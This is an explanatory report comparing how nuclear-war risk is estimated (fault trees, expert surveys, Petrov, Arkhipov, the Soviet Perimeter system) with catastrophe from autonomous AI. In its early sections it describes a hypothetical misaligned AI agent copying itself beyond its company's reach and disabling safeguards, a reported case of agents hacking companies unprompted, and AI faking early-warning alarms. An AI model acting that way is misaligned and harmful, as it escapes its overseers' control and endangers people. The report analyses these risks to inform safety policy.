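# Deliberately used weapons and autonomous agents as sources of catastrophe

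## The comparison between nuclear weapons and autonomous AI

Nuclear war and the loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could each kill a large share of humanity, and scientists, company heads and governments now often mention them together. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, and no AI system has yet caused deaths on that scale, so nobody can estimate the odds of either catastrophe from how often it has happened. Nuclear weapons, unlike advanced AI, do have a long record of crises, procedures and study, which analysts have used to estimate the risk of war. People who worry about AI draw freely on that record, but the two catastrophes would come about in different ways, which affects how much of the record they can soundly apply to AI.

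A nuclear war might start with a crisis between two nuclear-armed states over a piece of territory. One mobilises, the other responds, and at some point a leader concludes that waiting is more dangerous than striking. The leader gives an order, officers check that it is authentic, and crews launch the missiles. A person takes each of these steps and could have acted otherwise.

An AI catastrophe might start when a company trains an AI system to complete long tasks and rewards it for results. The training leaves the system with a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended, and their tests do not reveal the difference. The company releases the system, and customers give it access to their computers, accounts and money. The system later begins to take harmful steps because they serve its goal, such as copying itself to machines the company cannot reach or disabling a safeguard.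 Here too, people decided to train the system, release it and give it access, but none of them ordered the harm.

A simple estimate of the risk of nuclear war might multiply the number of serious crises expected in a year by the chance that a crisis ends in a launch order, and then by the chance that crews carry out the order. Estimating the chance of a launch order means judging what leaders want and fear, and how they have behaved under pressure. A catastrophe caused by autonomous AI involves no launch order, so this part of the estimate has no obvious substitute. A full estimate also needs a figure for how many people would die and some view of how far the fear of retaliation holds leaders back. Whether each part of the estimate carries over to AI has to be judged separately.

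### Basic terms

A tail risk is a small chance of an outcome far worse than the usual bad ones. The name comes from the thin end of a probability curve, where rare and extreme outcomes lie. Small errors in estimating these probabilities matter a great deal. If a catastrophe would kill a billion people, raising its estimated yearly probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 adds a million expected deaths a year, and hardly any evidence could show which estimate is right.

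Forecasters usually start with a reference class, a set of past cases they use to estimate how likely a new one is. An insurer pricing fire cover, for example, looks at fires in similar houses. For nuclear war, the class might be crises between nuclear-armed states or wars between great powers, and the estimate depends on which class they choose. Even the nuclear record provides less evidence than it seems to. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a warning by Zaidi and Dafoe, two scholars of early nuclear diplomacy, about the "n=1 problem", which is that nuclear weapons have arrived only once.

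There has been no AI catastrophe, so estimates of the risk have to rest on judgement. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Professor med KI-advarsel* (2026), a Norwegian news report, gives an example. An employee of the AI company Anthropic had put the risk that AI kills everyone on Earth by 2040 at more than 10 per cent. The BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, about the figure. He said that 10 per cent did not seem unreasonable and that the risk is very hard to calculate.

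An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. A system told to repair some software is an agent if it reads the code, runs tests and rewrites the faulty parts until the tests pass, whereas a program that answers one question and stops is barely an agent.

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers or users do not intend. It need not be hostile to people. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) includes among the dangers under discussion a thought experiment in which AI turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories. In the usual version, the system's only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. Loss of control means that people can no longer steer or stop an AI system. Misalignment alone is not loss of control, because developers who notice an unwanted goal in time can switch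 the system off and retrain it.

Deterrence means discouraging an opponent from an act by changing what it expects to result. A state practises deterrence by punishment when it threatens to harm the opponent in response, and deterrence by denial when it makes the act unlikely to succeed. Nuclear strategy relies heavily on punishment, which depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. States protect that ability by hiding submarines at sea and moving missiles by road and rail, so that an attacker cannot find and destroy them. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, the survival of such forces is central to mutually assured destruction, the condition in which whoever attacks first is also destroyed.

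### The comparison in public debate

The best-known version of the comparison is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco. It urges the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

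The sentence they signed ranks priorities. Someone can agree that two dangers deserve equal attention and still think one is ten times as likely as the other. The press release's headline made a bolder claim, placing the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". Neither the headline nor the sentence gives a probability or explains how the extinction would happen.

A year later, *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), criticized the statement, calling it misleading to equate AI with the sudden, extreme effects of a nuclear attack. It proposed a closer parallel in nuclear winter, the cold and failed harvests that could follow a nuclear war once smoke had blocked the sunlight. This objection concerns the speed and shape of the damage, not who or what would set it off.

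In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that the differences between nuclear weapons and AI outweigh the similarities. They grant that both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a large AI model needs advanced chips, with the United States and China controlling more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. But inspectors can tell a civilian nuclear programme from a military one, whereas the same AI system that helps a chemist find a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it. Private firms also lead AI development. In 2023 they built 51 notable machine learning models, while governments built two.

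Klyman and Piliero also drew up a chart of ten similarities and ten differences between nuclear weapons and AI. The similarities include catastrophic risk, arms races and the danger of miscalculation. The difference closest to autonomy is that AI "can resemble human intelligence", and no entry covers an AI system that does harm in pursuit of its own goal. The article is about stopping people from acquiring or misusing something dangerous. Its contrasts are persuasive on that subject but are little help in judging how likely a misaligned agent is to act.

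The analogy has since become more popular. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, writes that it has "won out" over its many rivals, though she thinks it is steering policy off course. Her examples include a US congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, and an energy secretary who in 2025 called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) discuss why AI's leading figures use it so often. One of those figures, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, likened selling advanced AI chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Remarks like these treat AI as an asset that a rival government might acquire,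 and have little to do with what an AI system might do by itself.

Bengio applies the nuclear analogy to autonomous AI. He told the news agency AFP in September 2026 that humanity is losing control of AI and needs guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, and The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) says he sees autonomous AI agents as the central threat. He therefore wants controls like those designed for states' weapons to work on systems that might act without any state's order. This is a claim about institutions and treaties, and it does not commit him to the view that the two dangers are equally likely or have similar causes.

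Horowitz and Kahn rejected the comparison in June 2025, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. AI, they wrote, is "not a weapon at all". They gave three reasons for rejecting the comparison. AI has uses across the entire economy, while the most important use of nuclear technology is the bomb. No ingredient of AI is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, since chips can be smuggled and better algorithms reduce the need for them. And a state either has the bomb or lacks it, whereas the strategic value of AI rises by degrees, although they allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might change this. These are strong reasons to doubt that an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency would work for AI, but they do little to show that AI is safe. If anything, nuclear estimates are harder to apply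 to AI because it is not a weapon, since a warhead stays where it is until someone fires it, while an agent is already acting.

Hatz offers the most careful defence of the analogy. She reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, and found that many of those lessons do not need the two technologies to be alike. Nuclear history supplies a vocabulary for rivalry and stability, and it makes bold proposals easier to discuss. People drafting an AI treaty can also learn from the failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to lock in American dominance.

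This defence works for policy but not for probabilities. An estimate of the likelihood of nuclear war is evidence about AI only to the extent that both risks have the same kinds of causes. The Modern War Institute article comes closest to explaining how the causes differ. Nuclear security is essentially a matter of controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties, while AI safety also involves controlling a system "that might outfox its creators".

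### Four kinds of case

Some nuclear dangers resemble the danger from autonomous AI more than others do. Four kinds of case, ordered from least to most removed from a human choice, help to make the comparison accurate.

In a deliberate nuclear strike, a national leader decides to use the weapons shortly before the launch, knowing what they will do. In the United States, the president has sole authority over this decision. Gibbons explains that an aide follows the president with the equipment for sending the order, and that the president carries a card that proves his or her identity. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. Singer argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that the fixation on AI launching the missiles has led researchers and policymakers to neglect more realistic threats. Deliberate misuse of AI also belongs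 in the category of deliberately used weapons, because a person who uses a model to design a pathogen has chosen the harm, much as a leader who orders a strike has.

A false alarm can lead to an inadvertent nuclear war, which a state starts because it wrongly believes it is already under nuclear attack. Its leader has only the few minutes before the supposed missiles would land to decide whether to launch. The danger is greatest where a state is prepared to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles on sensor evidence before any warhead has landed. Even then, a person gives the order and can doubt the sensors.

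With automated retaliation, leaders decide in advance, possibly years before any attack, that a system may order a return strike under certain conditions without any further decision from them. Russia reportedly still maintains a partly automated Soviet-era system, Perimeter. North Korea declared in 2022 that if an attack endangered its command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". Predelegation is similar, but leaders authorize subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, so an officer makes the last decision instead of a machine. In both cases, someone has chosen in advance the harm and the conditions that will trigger it.

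When an AI agent acts on its own goals, people first decide to build, release and connect the system, and the system then chooses the harmful act and when to carry it out. In a minor instance earlier in 2026, a "swarm" of OpenAI's agents hacked both OpenAI and another AI company on their own initiative, as Teknisk Ukeblad reported. This shows that agents can do serious harm that nobody ordered. It is much harder to infer from one event how often they will do so, or whether such harm could grow into a catastrophe.

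The two cases can also combine. In Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026), a computer science professor warned that AI could "convince people to initiate nuclear war, by hacking early warning systems". A leader would then order the strike because of a false alarm produced by an AI system. An error rate estimated from faulty sensors and misread signals would not account for this risk, because the system could choose when to send the warning and design it to convince the officers on duty.

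## How the risk of nuclear war is calculated from human decisions

The world saw one nuclear war in the 72 years from 1945, at the end of the Second World War, which suggests a rate of 1 in 72 a year. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) gives several reasons to distrust that figure. The United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear when it bombed Japan, because no other country had nuclear weapons. The risk also changes from year to year with politics, and some later incidents might have ended in war. Finally, a large enough war would have left few people alive to study the record, so the record will look reassuring to anyone able to study it.

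Analysts estimate the risk of nuclear war by multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps that lead to it. Some steps, such as false signals from sensors, happen often enough for analysts to count them, but estimates of the decision to fire rely almost entirely on judgement.

### Inclination and threshold

Baum and colleagues define nuclear war as a nuclear attack by one state on another. They describe the decision to attack with two quantities, inclination and threshold. A state's inclination is how strongly it, or the people in it who are able to launch, want to make a nuclear attack. Its threshold is how strong that inclination has to be before they launch.

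The inclination to use nuclear weapons and the threshold for using them both change over time. A war, a crisis or a false alarm raises the inclination. The international norm against using nuclear weapons raises the threshold, and conventional missiles that can hit the same targets may also raise it. Small nuclear weapons may lower it. A dovish president tends to have a higher threshold than a hawkish one, but the risk could still be greater under the dovish president if another country's aggression raised the inclination enough.

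Nobody can observe the inclination or the threshold, so the model gives each a range of possible values, some likelier than others. The probability of war at a given moment is the probability that the inclination is above the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader's inclination is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 50, and the threshold anywhere from 40 to 100. The chance that the inclination is higher is about 1.7 per cent. If a crisis adds 10 points to the inclination, the chance rises to 6.7 per cent. This modest shift quadruples the risk because war can happen only where the top of the inclination range overlaps the bottom of the threshold range. Estimates differ so much because they depend on these ends of the ranges, which analysts know least about.

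### Fourteen scenarios and sixty incidents

Baum and colleagues list 14 ways in which a nuclear war could start. In six of them, a state strikes first, knowing that it is not under nuclear attack. These six scenarios begin with a war in which a nuclear-armed state is a main belligerent, a proxy war in which such states only support others, or a crisis without fighting. Each of these can escalate either because leaders want it to or even though they don't.

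In the other eight scenarios, a state wrongly believes that another state has attacked it with nuclear weapons. Four of these begin with a real nuclear explosion that no government meant as an act of war. Someone might detonate a state's weapon without authority, terrorists might build and explode a bomb, or a weapon might go off by accident, at home or abroad. The other four begin with a false alarm, which could come from a military exercise, a harmless event such as the launch of a research rocket, an operator's mistake, or a technical fault.

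The overall rate of nuclear war is then a sum of two products:

λ(war) = λ(threat) × P(first strike) + λ(false belief) × P(mistaken retaliation)

λ is the number of events per year, and P is the probability that such an event leads to a launch. Both values of P depend on what leaders would do.

Baum and colleagues compiled 60 historical incidents, including the war of 1945, to help estimate these numbers. The incidents fall into the following groups.

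| How war could have started | Scenarios | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional escalation of a war or crisis | 3 | 29 |
| Unintended escalation of a war or crisis | 3 | 5 |
| Nuclear explosion that is not an act of war | 4 | 11 |
| False alarm | 4 | 15 |

The incidents vary widely in seriousness. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy considered a first strike, and American officials drew up a plan to hit 1,077 targets in the Soviet bloc. In 2014 the Islamic State tried to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist. Two scenarios, the unintended escalation of a proxy war and an accidental explosion on foreign soil, have no incidents on the list. The list is also more complete for American incidents and for conventional wars than for the rest, so the counts do not reliably show how often each kind occurs. Baum and colleagues decline to calculate a total probability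 because it would involve too much guesswork at this stage.

In 2008, Martin Hellman published a calculation of the yearly risk of a nuclear war growing out of a crisis like the one over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, or 0.06 a year, and one of the three did. He put the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 per cent, and used the same range for the chance that this use leads to full-scale war. Multiplying the four numbers gives a risk of between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200 a year. The entire spread comes from the last two probabilities, which are for steps that have never happened. Kennedy guessed that the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban crisis was one in three, according to Bunn (2026) in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*.

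### A fault tree for false alarms

The most detailed public calculation deals with inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an accident into the events that must combine to cause it, each with a probability or rate. Their tree follows the procedure at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, and they assume that Russia's is similar. In calm times an alarm has to pass through four stages:

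1. One kind of sensor indicates an attack. A satellite may detect the heat of a rocket, or a radar may pick up an object in flight. Officers hold a Missile Display Conference to investigate.
2. A different kind of sensor confirms the signal, and NORAD holds a Threat Assessment Conference.
3. If NORAD has high confidence that the attack is real, it calls a Missile Attack Conference, which brings in the president and the defence secretary.
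4. The leaders decide whether to launch before the incoming warheads can disrupt a coordinated response.

A crisis shortens this sequence. A signal from a single kind of sensor can then reach the leaders if officers fail to explain it in time. Barrett and colleagues put the average time needed to explain such a signal at about three and a half minutes, and calculate the chance that it remains unexplained as e^(−w/y), where w is the time available and y is that average. About 1 per cent of alarms remain unexplained with 16 minutes available, their best guess for Russia when the signal suggests land-based missiles, but 75 per cent do with only one minute. Missiles fired from a submarine near the Russian coast would leave almost no time. If both countries kept their submarines far from each other's shores, the model's median risk would fall by about two-thirds, because people would have longer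 to find the mistake.

Where several conditions must all hold for a launch, their probabilities are multiplied. Where any one of several kinds of alarm could start the sequence, the rates are added. The yearly rate of inadvertent war is therefore

λ = Σ xᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …

where xᵢ is the yearly number of alarms of one kind and the p's are the probabilities that such an alarm passes each later stage. For a single kind of alarm, this means the alarm rate times the chance of confirmation, times the chance of reaching the leaders, times the chance that they launch. The formula treats alarms as arriving at random, which would be wrong for an adversary who chose the moment to cause one. It also leaves out automated retaliation, so a system such as Russia's Perimeter would need a tree of its own.

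The main inputs are as follows.

| Input | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms from one kind of sensor | 43 to 255 a year | US records, 1977–1983 |
| Alarms confirmed by a second kind | None in four years, two a year in three | US records, 1977–1983 |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis in a year | 0 to 0.06, most likely 0.02 | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
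| Chance that leaders launch, calm period | One-third on average | One case, in 1995 |
| Chance that leaders launch, crisis | One-half on average | No cases |

The high launch probabilities in the last two rows come from a standard formula for events that have never happened, set out in the *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to the article. The formula starts with every probability from 0 to 1 being equally likely, then adjusts for each occasion on which the event could have happened and did not. After n such occasions, the average probability is 1/(n + 2). The one occasion for calm periods came in January 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket appeared on Russian radar as a possible American missile. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the case used to authorize a nuclear launch. He did not fire, so the average is one-third. No past occasion seemed to apply to crises,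 so n is 0 and the average is one-half. That figure reflects a lack of data and is not evidence that presidents would fire half the time.

Barrett and colleagues ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing the inputs from their ranges each time. The median annual probability of inadvertent war was 0.009, and 90 per cent of the results lay between 0.0002 and 0.07, a 350-fold range. When the calculation assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median fell to 0.003 and the 90 per cent interval ran from 0.00001 to 0.05.

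These numbers may be too high, because the estimate of how often crises occur relies on the Cold War and the alarm counts were already three decades old in 2013, since NORAD stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s. But the tree also omits many ways the systems could fail, which could make the numbers too low. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to put more weight on the ranges and overall trends than on any single value.

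### Removing the leaders' refusal

Anyone applying a nuclear estimate to AI needs to know how much of the low figure comes from people refusing to launch. One can test this with the fault tree by setting the chance that leaders launch on a false alarm to 1 and comparing the results. The comparison below uses averages because averages of independent inputs, unlike medians, can be multiplied together.

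In calm periods, a second kind of sensor confirms on average 0.86 alarms a year in each country, or about 1.7 in the two together. That makes roughly 63 alarms from 1975 to 2012, the 37 years the model covers. Barrett and colleagues use the same formula for the chance that such an alarm reaches the leaders, which gives 1/65, or 0.015. Leaders would therefore face a false alarm about 0.026 times a year, or once in 38 years. The rate of war is then about 0.009 a year if the chance of launch is one in three, and 0.026 if launch is certain.

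For crises, the published average is about 0.01 a year. Leaders launch half the time in the model, so certain launch would double it.

| Average yearly rate | Leaders may refuse | Leaders always launch |
|---|---|---|
| Calm periods | 0.009 | 0.026 |
| Crises | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Total | about 0.02 | about 0.05 |

Removing the possibility that leaders refuse to launch thus raises the risk from about 1 in 50 a year to about 1 in 20. The increase is small because the model includes little restraint by leaders. If leaders would launch on only 1 false alarm in 100, the risk would be about 1 in 2,000 a year. The assumption about refusal can therefore change the estimate a hundredfold, and the evidence for it comes from a single incident in 1995.

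In calm periods, most of the protection comes from the officers and procedures that stop alarms before they reach the leaders. If every confirmed alarm reached the leaders and every leader launched, there would be 1.7 wars a year. Thirty-seven years of peace would then be practically impossible, so the record shows that this filter works. It is partly human judgement and partly technical, since NORAD normally reports high confidence only when more than one radar confirms the launch.

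The record of 37 years without nuclear war is much weaker evidence that leaders would refuse to launch. Even if they always launched, and this led to 0.05 wars a year, there would still be about a one-in-six chance of 37 years without a war. Barrett and colleagues make a similar check and find that the absence of war is statistically inconsistent only with average estimates above 0.08 wars a year.

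The formula behind the 1/65 estimate treats the number of alarms that have reached leaders as zero, although the alarm over the Norwegian rocket reached Yeltsin. Counting it would double the calm-period risk. The result also depends little on how many alarms there are. With fewer alarms, the formula gives each one a higher chance of reaching leaders, which nearly cancels out the drop in number. The figure of one false alarm in 38 years therefore mostly reflects the length of the period, which was 37 years.

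Both filters let officers and leaders prevent a catastrophe by doing nothing, but people would have to notice what a harmful AI agent was doing and stop it.

### From one year to several decades

A yearly rate can be turned into the probability of at least one war over t years with the formula

P(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

provided the rate stays constant. The table applies it to several of the rates above. At these low values, a yearly probability and a yearly rate are almost the same number.

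| Yearly rate | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 (low end of the 90 per cent interval) | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 0.009 (median) | 9% | 24% | 36% |
| 0.05 (leaders always launch) | 39% | 78% | 92% |
| 0.07 (high end of the interval) | 50% | 88% | 97% |

Bunn points out that even a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 adds up over the long term. The fault tree's median is higher, and implies a chance of more than one in three within 50 years.

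Converting an annual rate of war into a probability over many years can mislead when the rate is uncertain. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 0.0002 or 0.07. Converting the average of the two rates gives an 83 per cent chance of war within 50 years. The correct answer is 49 per cent, which comes from converting each rate separately, to 1 and 97 per cent, and then averaging the results. The risk also varies over time. A few weeks of crisis can carry as much danger as decades of calm, and a government that gets through the crisis has removed much of the risk for that period.

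### Petrov and Arkhipov

Stanislav Petrov is one of two men famous for refusing to take a step toward nuclear war. He was the officer on duty on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite indicated that a missile was on its way from the United States. He thought it was a false alarm and did not report it to his superiors. He was right; the satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

Petrov could not have launched anything himself. In the fault tree, his decision comes before the leaders' conference, and Barrett and colleagues class the alarm as roughly equivalent to a Threat Assessment Conference that went no further. If he had passed it on, his superiors and then the Soviet leadership would still have had to believe it, and the ground radars would have detected no missile. How much he reduced the risk depends on what they would have done, which nobody knows. His case is good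 evidence that a junior officer can stop a false alarm, but much weaker evidence that he alone prevented a war.

The case of Vasili Arkhipov is harder to interpret because the accounts conflict. On or around 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had been out of contact with Moscow for two days and could not tell whether war had begun. According to some accounts, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, and Arkhipov, the second captain, refused to allow its launch. In one version, he overruled both of the other officers involved.

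The submarine's communications officer later gave a different account in an interview. He said Arkhipov did help calm the captain and there was a danger of an accident, but the crew were never close to firing the torpedo on purpose. Sources also disagree about whether the crew had the authority to fire without orders from Moscow.

Baum and colleagues use the incident to illustrate their model. In the dramatic version, Savitsky's inclination to fire crossed his threshold but Arkhipov's did not, so the submarine as a whole did not fire. That would make the incident a very near miss that depended on who happened to be aboard. In the communications officer's version, the episode was frightening, but the angry Savitsky calmed down and even his inclination stayed below the threshold. The officer was there, so his testimony is a good reason not to treat the veto as established fact, though his memory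 could be wrong too.

Neither incident fits the fault tree's last step, since no national leader was involved. If Petrov, Arkhipov and Yeltsin were nonetheless counted as three refusals of the same kind, the formula would lower the average chance of launch from one in three to one in five. Lowering it to one in 100 would take 98 refusals. Famous cases can show that people sometimes refuse, but they are far too few to establish that refusal is nearly certain.

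### How close the near misses came

Historians and analysts disagree about how close the other incidents came to war. *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report by Lewis and co-authors for the think tank Chatham House, argued that many of them came quite close. Tertrais argued in 2017 that none since the Second World War had. Baum and colleagues cite both works to show how far experts differ, and leave others to judge how close each incident came.

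Some of the incidents support Tertrais. In November 1979 a technician mistakenly loaded a training tape into a working NORAD computer, which then showed a major Soviet attack. Crews went on high alert, but radars and satellites showed nothing, and officers ended their conference about the warning after six minutes. In 1960 a new radar system registered the rising moon as a missile attack. NORAD officers saw no other evidence of an attack and doubted that the Soviet Union would strike while its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was visiting New York.

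In other cases the checks were missing. On 28 October 1962, just after the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile would hit Florida shortly after nine in the morning. They had mistaken a satellite for a missile while a test tape was running. The radars that could have corrected them were out of operation, and the operators discovered the mistake only after the expected explosion failed to occur. The incident makes it hard to argue that the safeguards always worked as intended, but it does not show that anyone was about to order a launch. Lewis and co-authors seem to have a stronger case about the weakness of the safeguards than about how close leaders came to firing.

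The dispute has a large effect on any estimate, because the same list of incidents is compatible with very different yearly rates of war. Besides the war of 1945, the dataset contains 59 incidents spread over about 72 years. If their average risk of war were 1 in 100, the yearly rate would be about 0.008, close to the median of the fault tree. If the average were 1 in 10,000, the rate would be about 0.00008.

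### What forecasters expect

Another approach is to ask well-informed people to estimate the risk. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The experts had to have at least five years of relevant work, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. Between March and May 2024, participants completed a survey on the causes of nuclear war, and between June and August nearly all of them completed another on policies. The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys.

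The main question was how likely it is that, by 2045, nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median answer was 5 per cent among experts, 1 per cent among superforecasters and 10 per cent among 401 members of the public. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1 to 18.5 per cent. Those who gave high estimates pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, new military technology and the decline of arms control. Those who gave low estimates relied on deterrence and the rationality of most leaders, and some doubted that a nuclear war would kill as many as 10 million people.

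Williams and colleagues also asked about the chance of different kinds of nuclear detonation before 2030, with definitions taken from the fault-tree article.

| Detonation before 2030 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 1% | 0.5% |
| Inadvertent | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Accidental | 1% | 0.05% |

The row for inadvertent detonations can be compared directly with the fault tree. The fault tree's median of 0.009 a year implies a chance of about 5 per cent over the same period, for the United States and Russia alone. The median expert's estimate is about a quarter of that, and the median superforecaster's is about a fiftieth. One plausible explanation is that the forecasters think leaders are far more likely to doubt an alarm than the fault tree's formula assumes. They may be right, but nobody has the data to check. Most of the evidence that good forecasters beat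 chance comes from questions that resolve within six months, and forecasters have had no nuclear wars to learn from.

A later article on the survey gives the same medians of 5 and 1 per cent. According to the summary in the Managing the Atom Project's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), an announcement of a Harvard seminar, respondents attached relatively little importance to ending the US president's sole authority to launch. They thought a communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would reduce the risk more. The median expert in the 2024 report expected such a network to cut the risk by a quarter.

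Experts disagree about the risk of nuclear war even when they estimate it in smaller steps. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, held three workshops in 2024 with 36 participants. They presented crises set in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China, each beginning with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance of moving from each level of violence to the next, up to a nuclear strike on an American state. Their estimates differed enormously, which Kwong and colleagues attribute mainly to conflicting views of how escalation works. They also cite a March 2022 exercise in which eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the risk of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon in London during the following month. The forecasters' answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion.

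Governments still act on such estimates. In the autumn of 2022, American intelligence agencies estimated a 50 per cent chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine if a certain condition were met. Kwong and colleagues, citing the journalist Bob Woodward, say the condition was the encirclement of Russian troops in Kherson, while Bunn says it was a threat to Crimea. The estimate apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow of the consequences. The condition was not met, so the estimate was never tested, and the warnings may have changed the odds.

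More recent surveys show growing worry about war but do not give a probability of nuclear use. Between February and April 2026, about 1,300 people from government, business, universities and other organizations answered a United Nations survey on global risks. Seventy-six per cent expected a large-scale war to affect a significant share of humanity within seven years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026). The question was not specifically about nuclear weapons, and the UN report describes its rankings as measures of perception. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) observed that assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty.

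## Perimeter, the Soviet system for automated retaliation

A state that waits for proof of a nuclear attack before retaliating may lose the leaders who would order retaliation. The Soviet Union built Perimeter so that its surviving missiles would still receive a launch order if that happened. The better evidence suggests that a few officers in a bunker would have decided whether to launch, though the officials who worked on the system contradict one another. Popular accounts call the system the Dead Hand and often describe it as fully automatic, which would make it the closest nuclear precedent for an AI that kills without orders.

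### The problem of a decapitating strike

In the second half of the 1960s, a high-level Soviet commission recommended that the country absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains that this seemed feasible because American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos, and that Soviet radars were too close to home to give leaders time to launch on warning. For the plan to work, both the missiles and some means of ordering their launch had to survive an attack.

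The means of ordering a launch was the weaker of the two. Soviet command was so centralized that losing the top leadership and the central command post could have prevented any reply, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book that Podvig edited. Russia still requires more than one person to approve a launch. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, writes that the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff (the top military body) each have a briefcase for sending the authorization, and that the missile forces need codes from at least two of them. This rule guards against one reckless leader, but it also lets an enemy block a normal launch by killing two of the three.

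The danger seemed to grow in December 1983, when the United States installed Pershing II missiles in West Germany. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) reports that Soviet planners assumed they would have only 10 to 15 minutes between detecting an attack on radar and impact. Vitalii Kataev, who had worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee, thought the Pershings could only be meant for the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles. He said so in an interview for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the US Defense Department. The Pershings made an existing problem more urgent. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) dates the idea for Perimeter to the 1970s.

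### From activation to launch

The fullest descriptions, by Podvig, Thompson and *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, differ in detail but give roughly the same sequence:

1. In a crisis, national leaders issue a preliminary command. In peacetime the equipment is physically unable to carry out a launch order. The preliminary command connects it, and authorizes a reserve command post to order a strike if certain conditions hold.
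2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on home territory by measuring light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure.
3. The system checks its links to the General Staff. If the links still work and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, it shuts down, since someone senior is presumably alive to decide.
4. If the sensors have registered explosions and the links are dead, authority to launch passes to the crew on duty in a protected bunker.
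5. If the crew orders a launch, command rockets take off from hardened silos. They carry radio transmitters instead of warheads, and for 20 to 50 minutes they broadcast the launch order and codes to the missile fields below. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their own crews.

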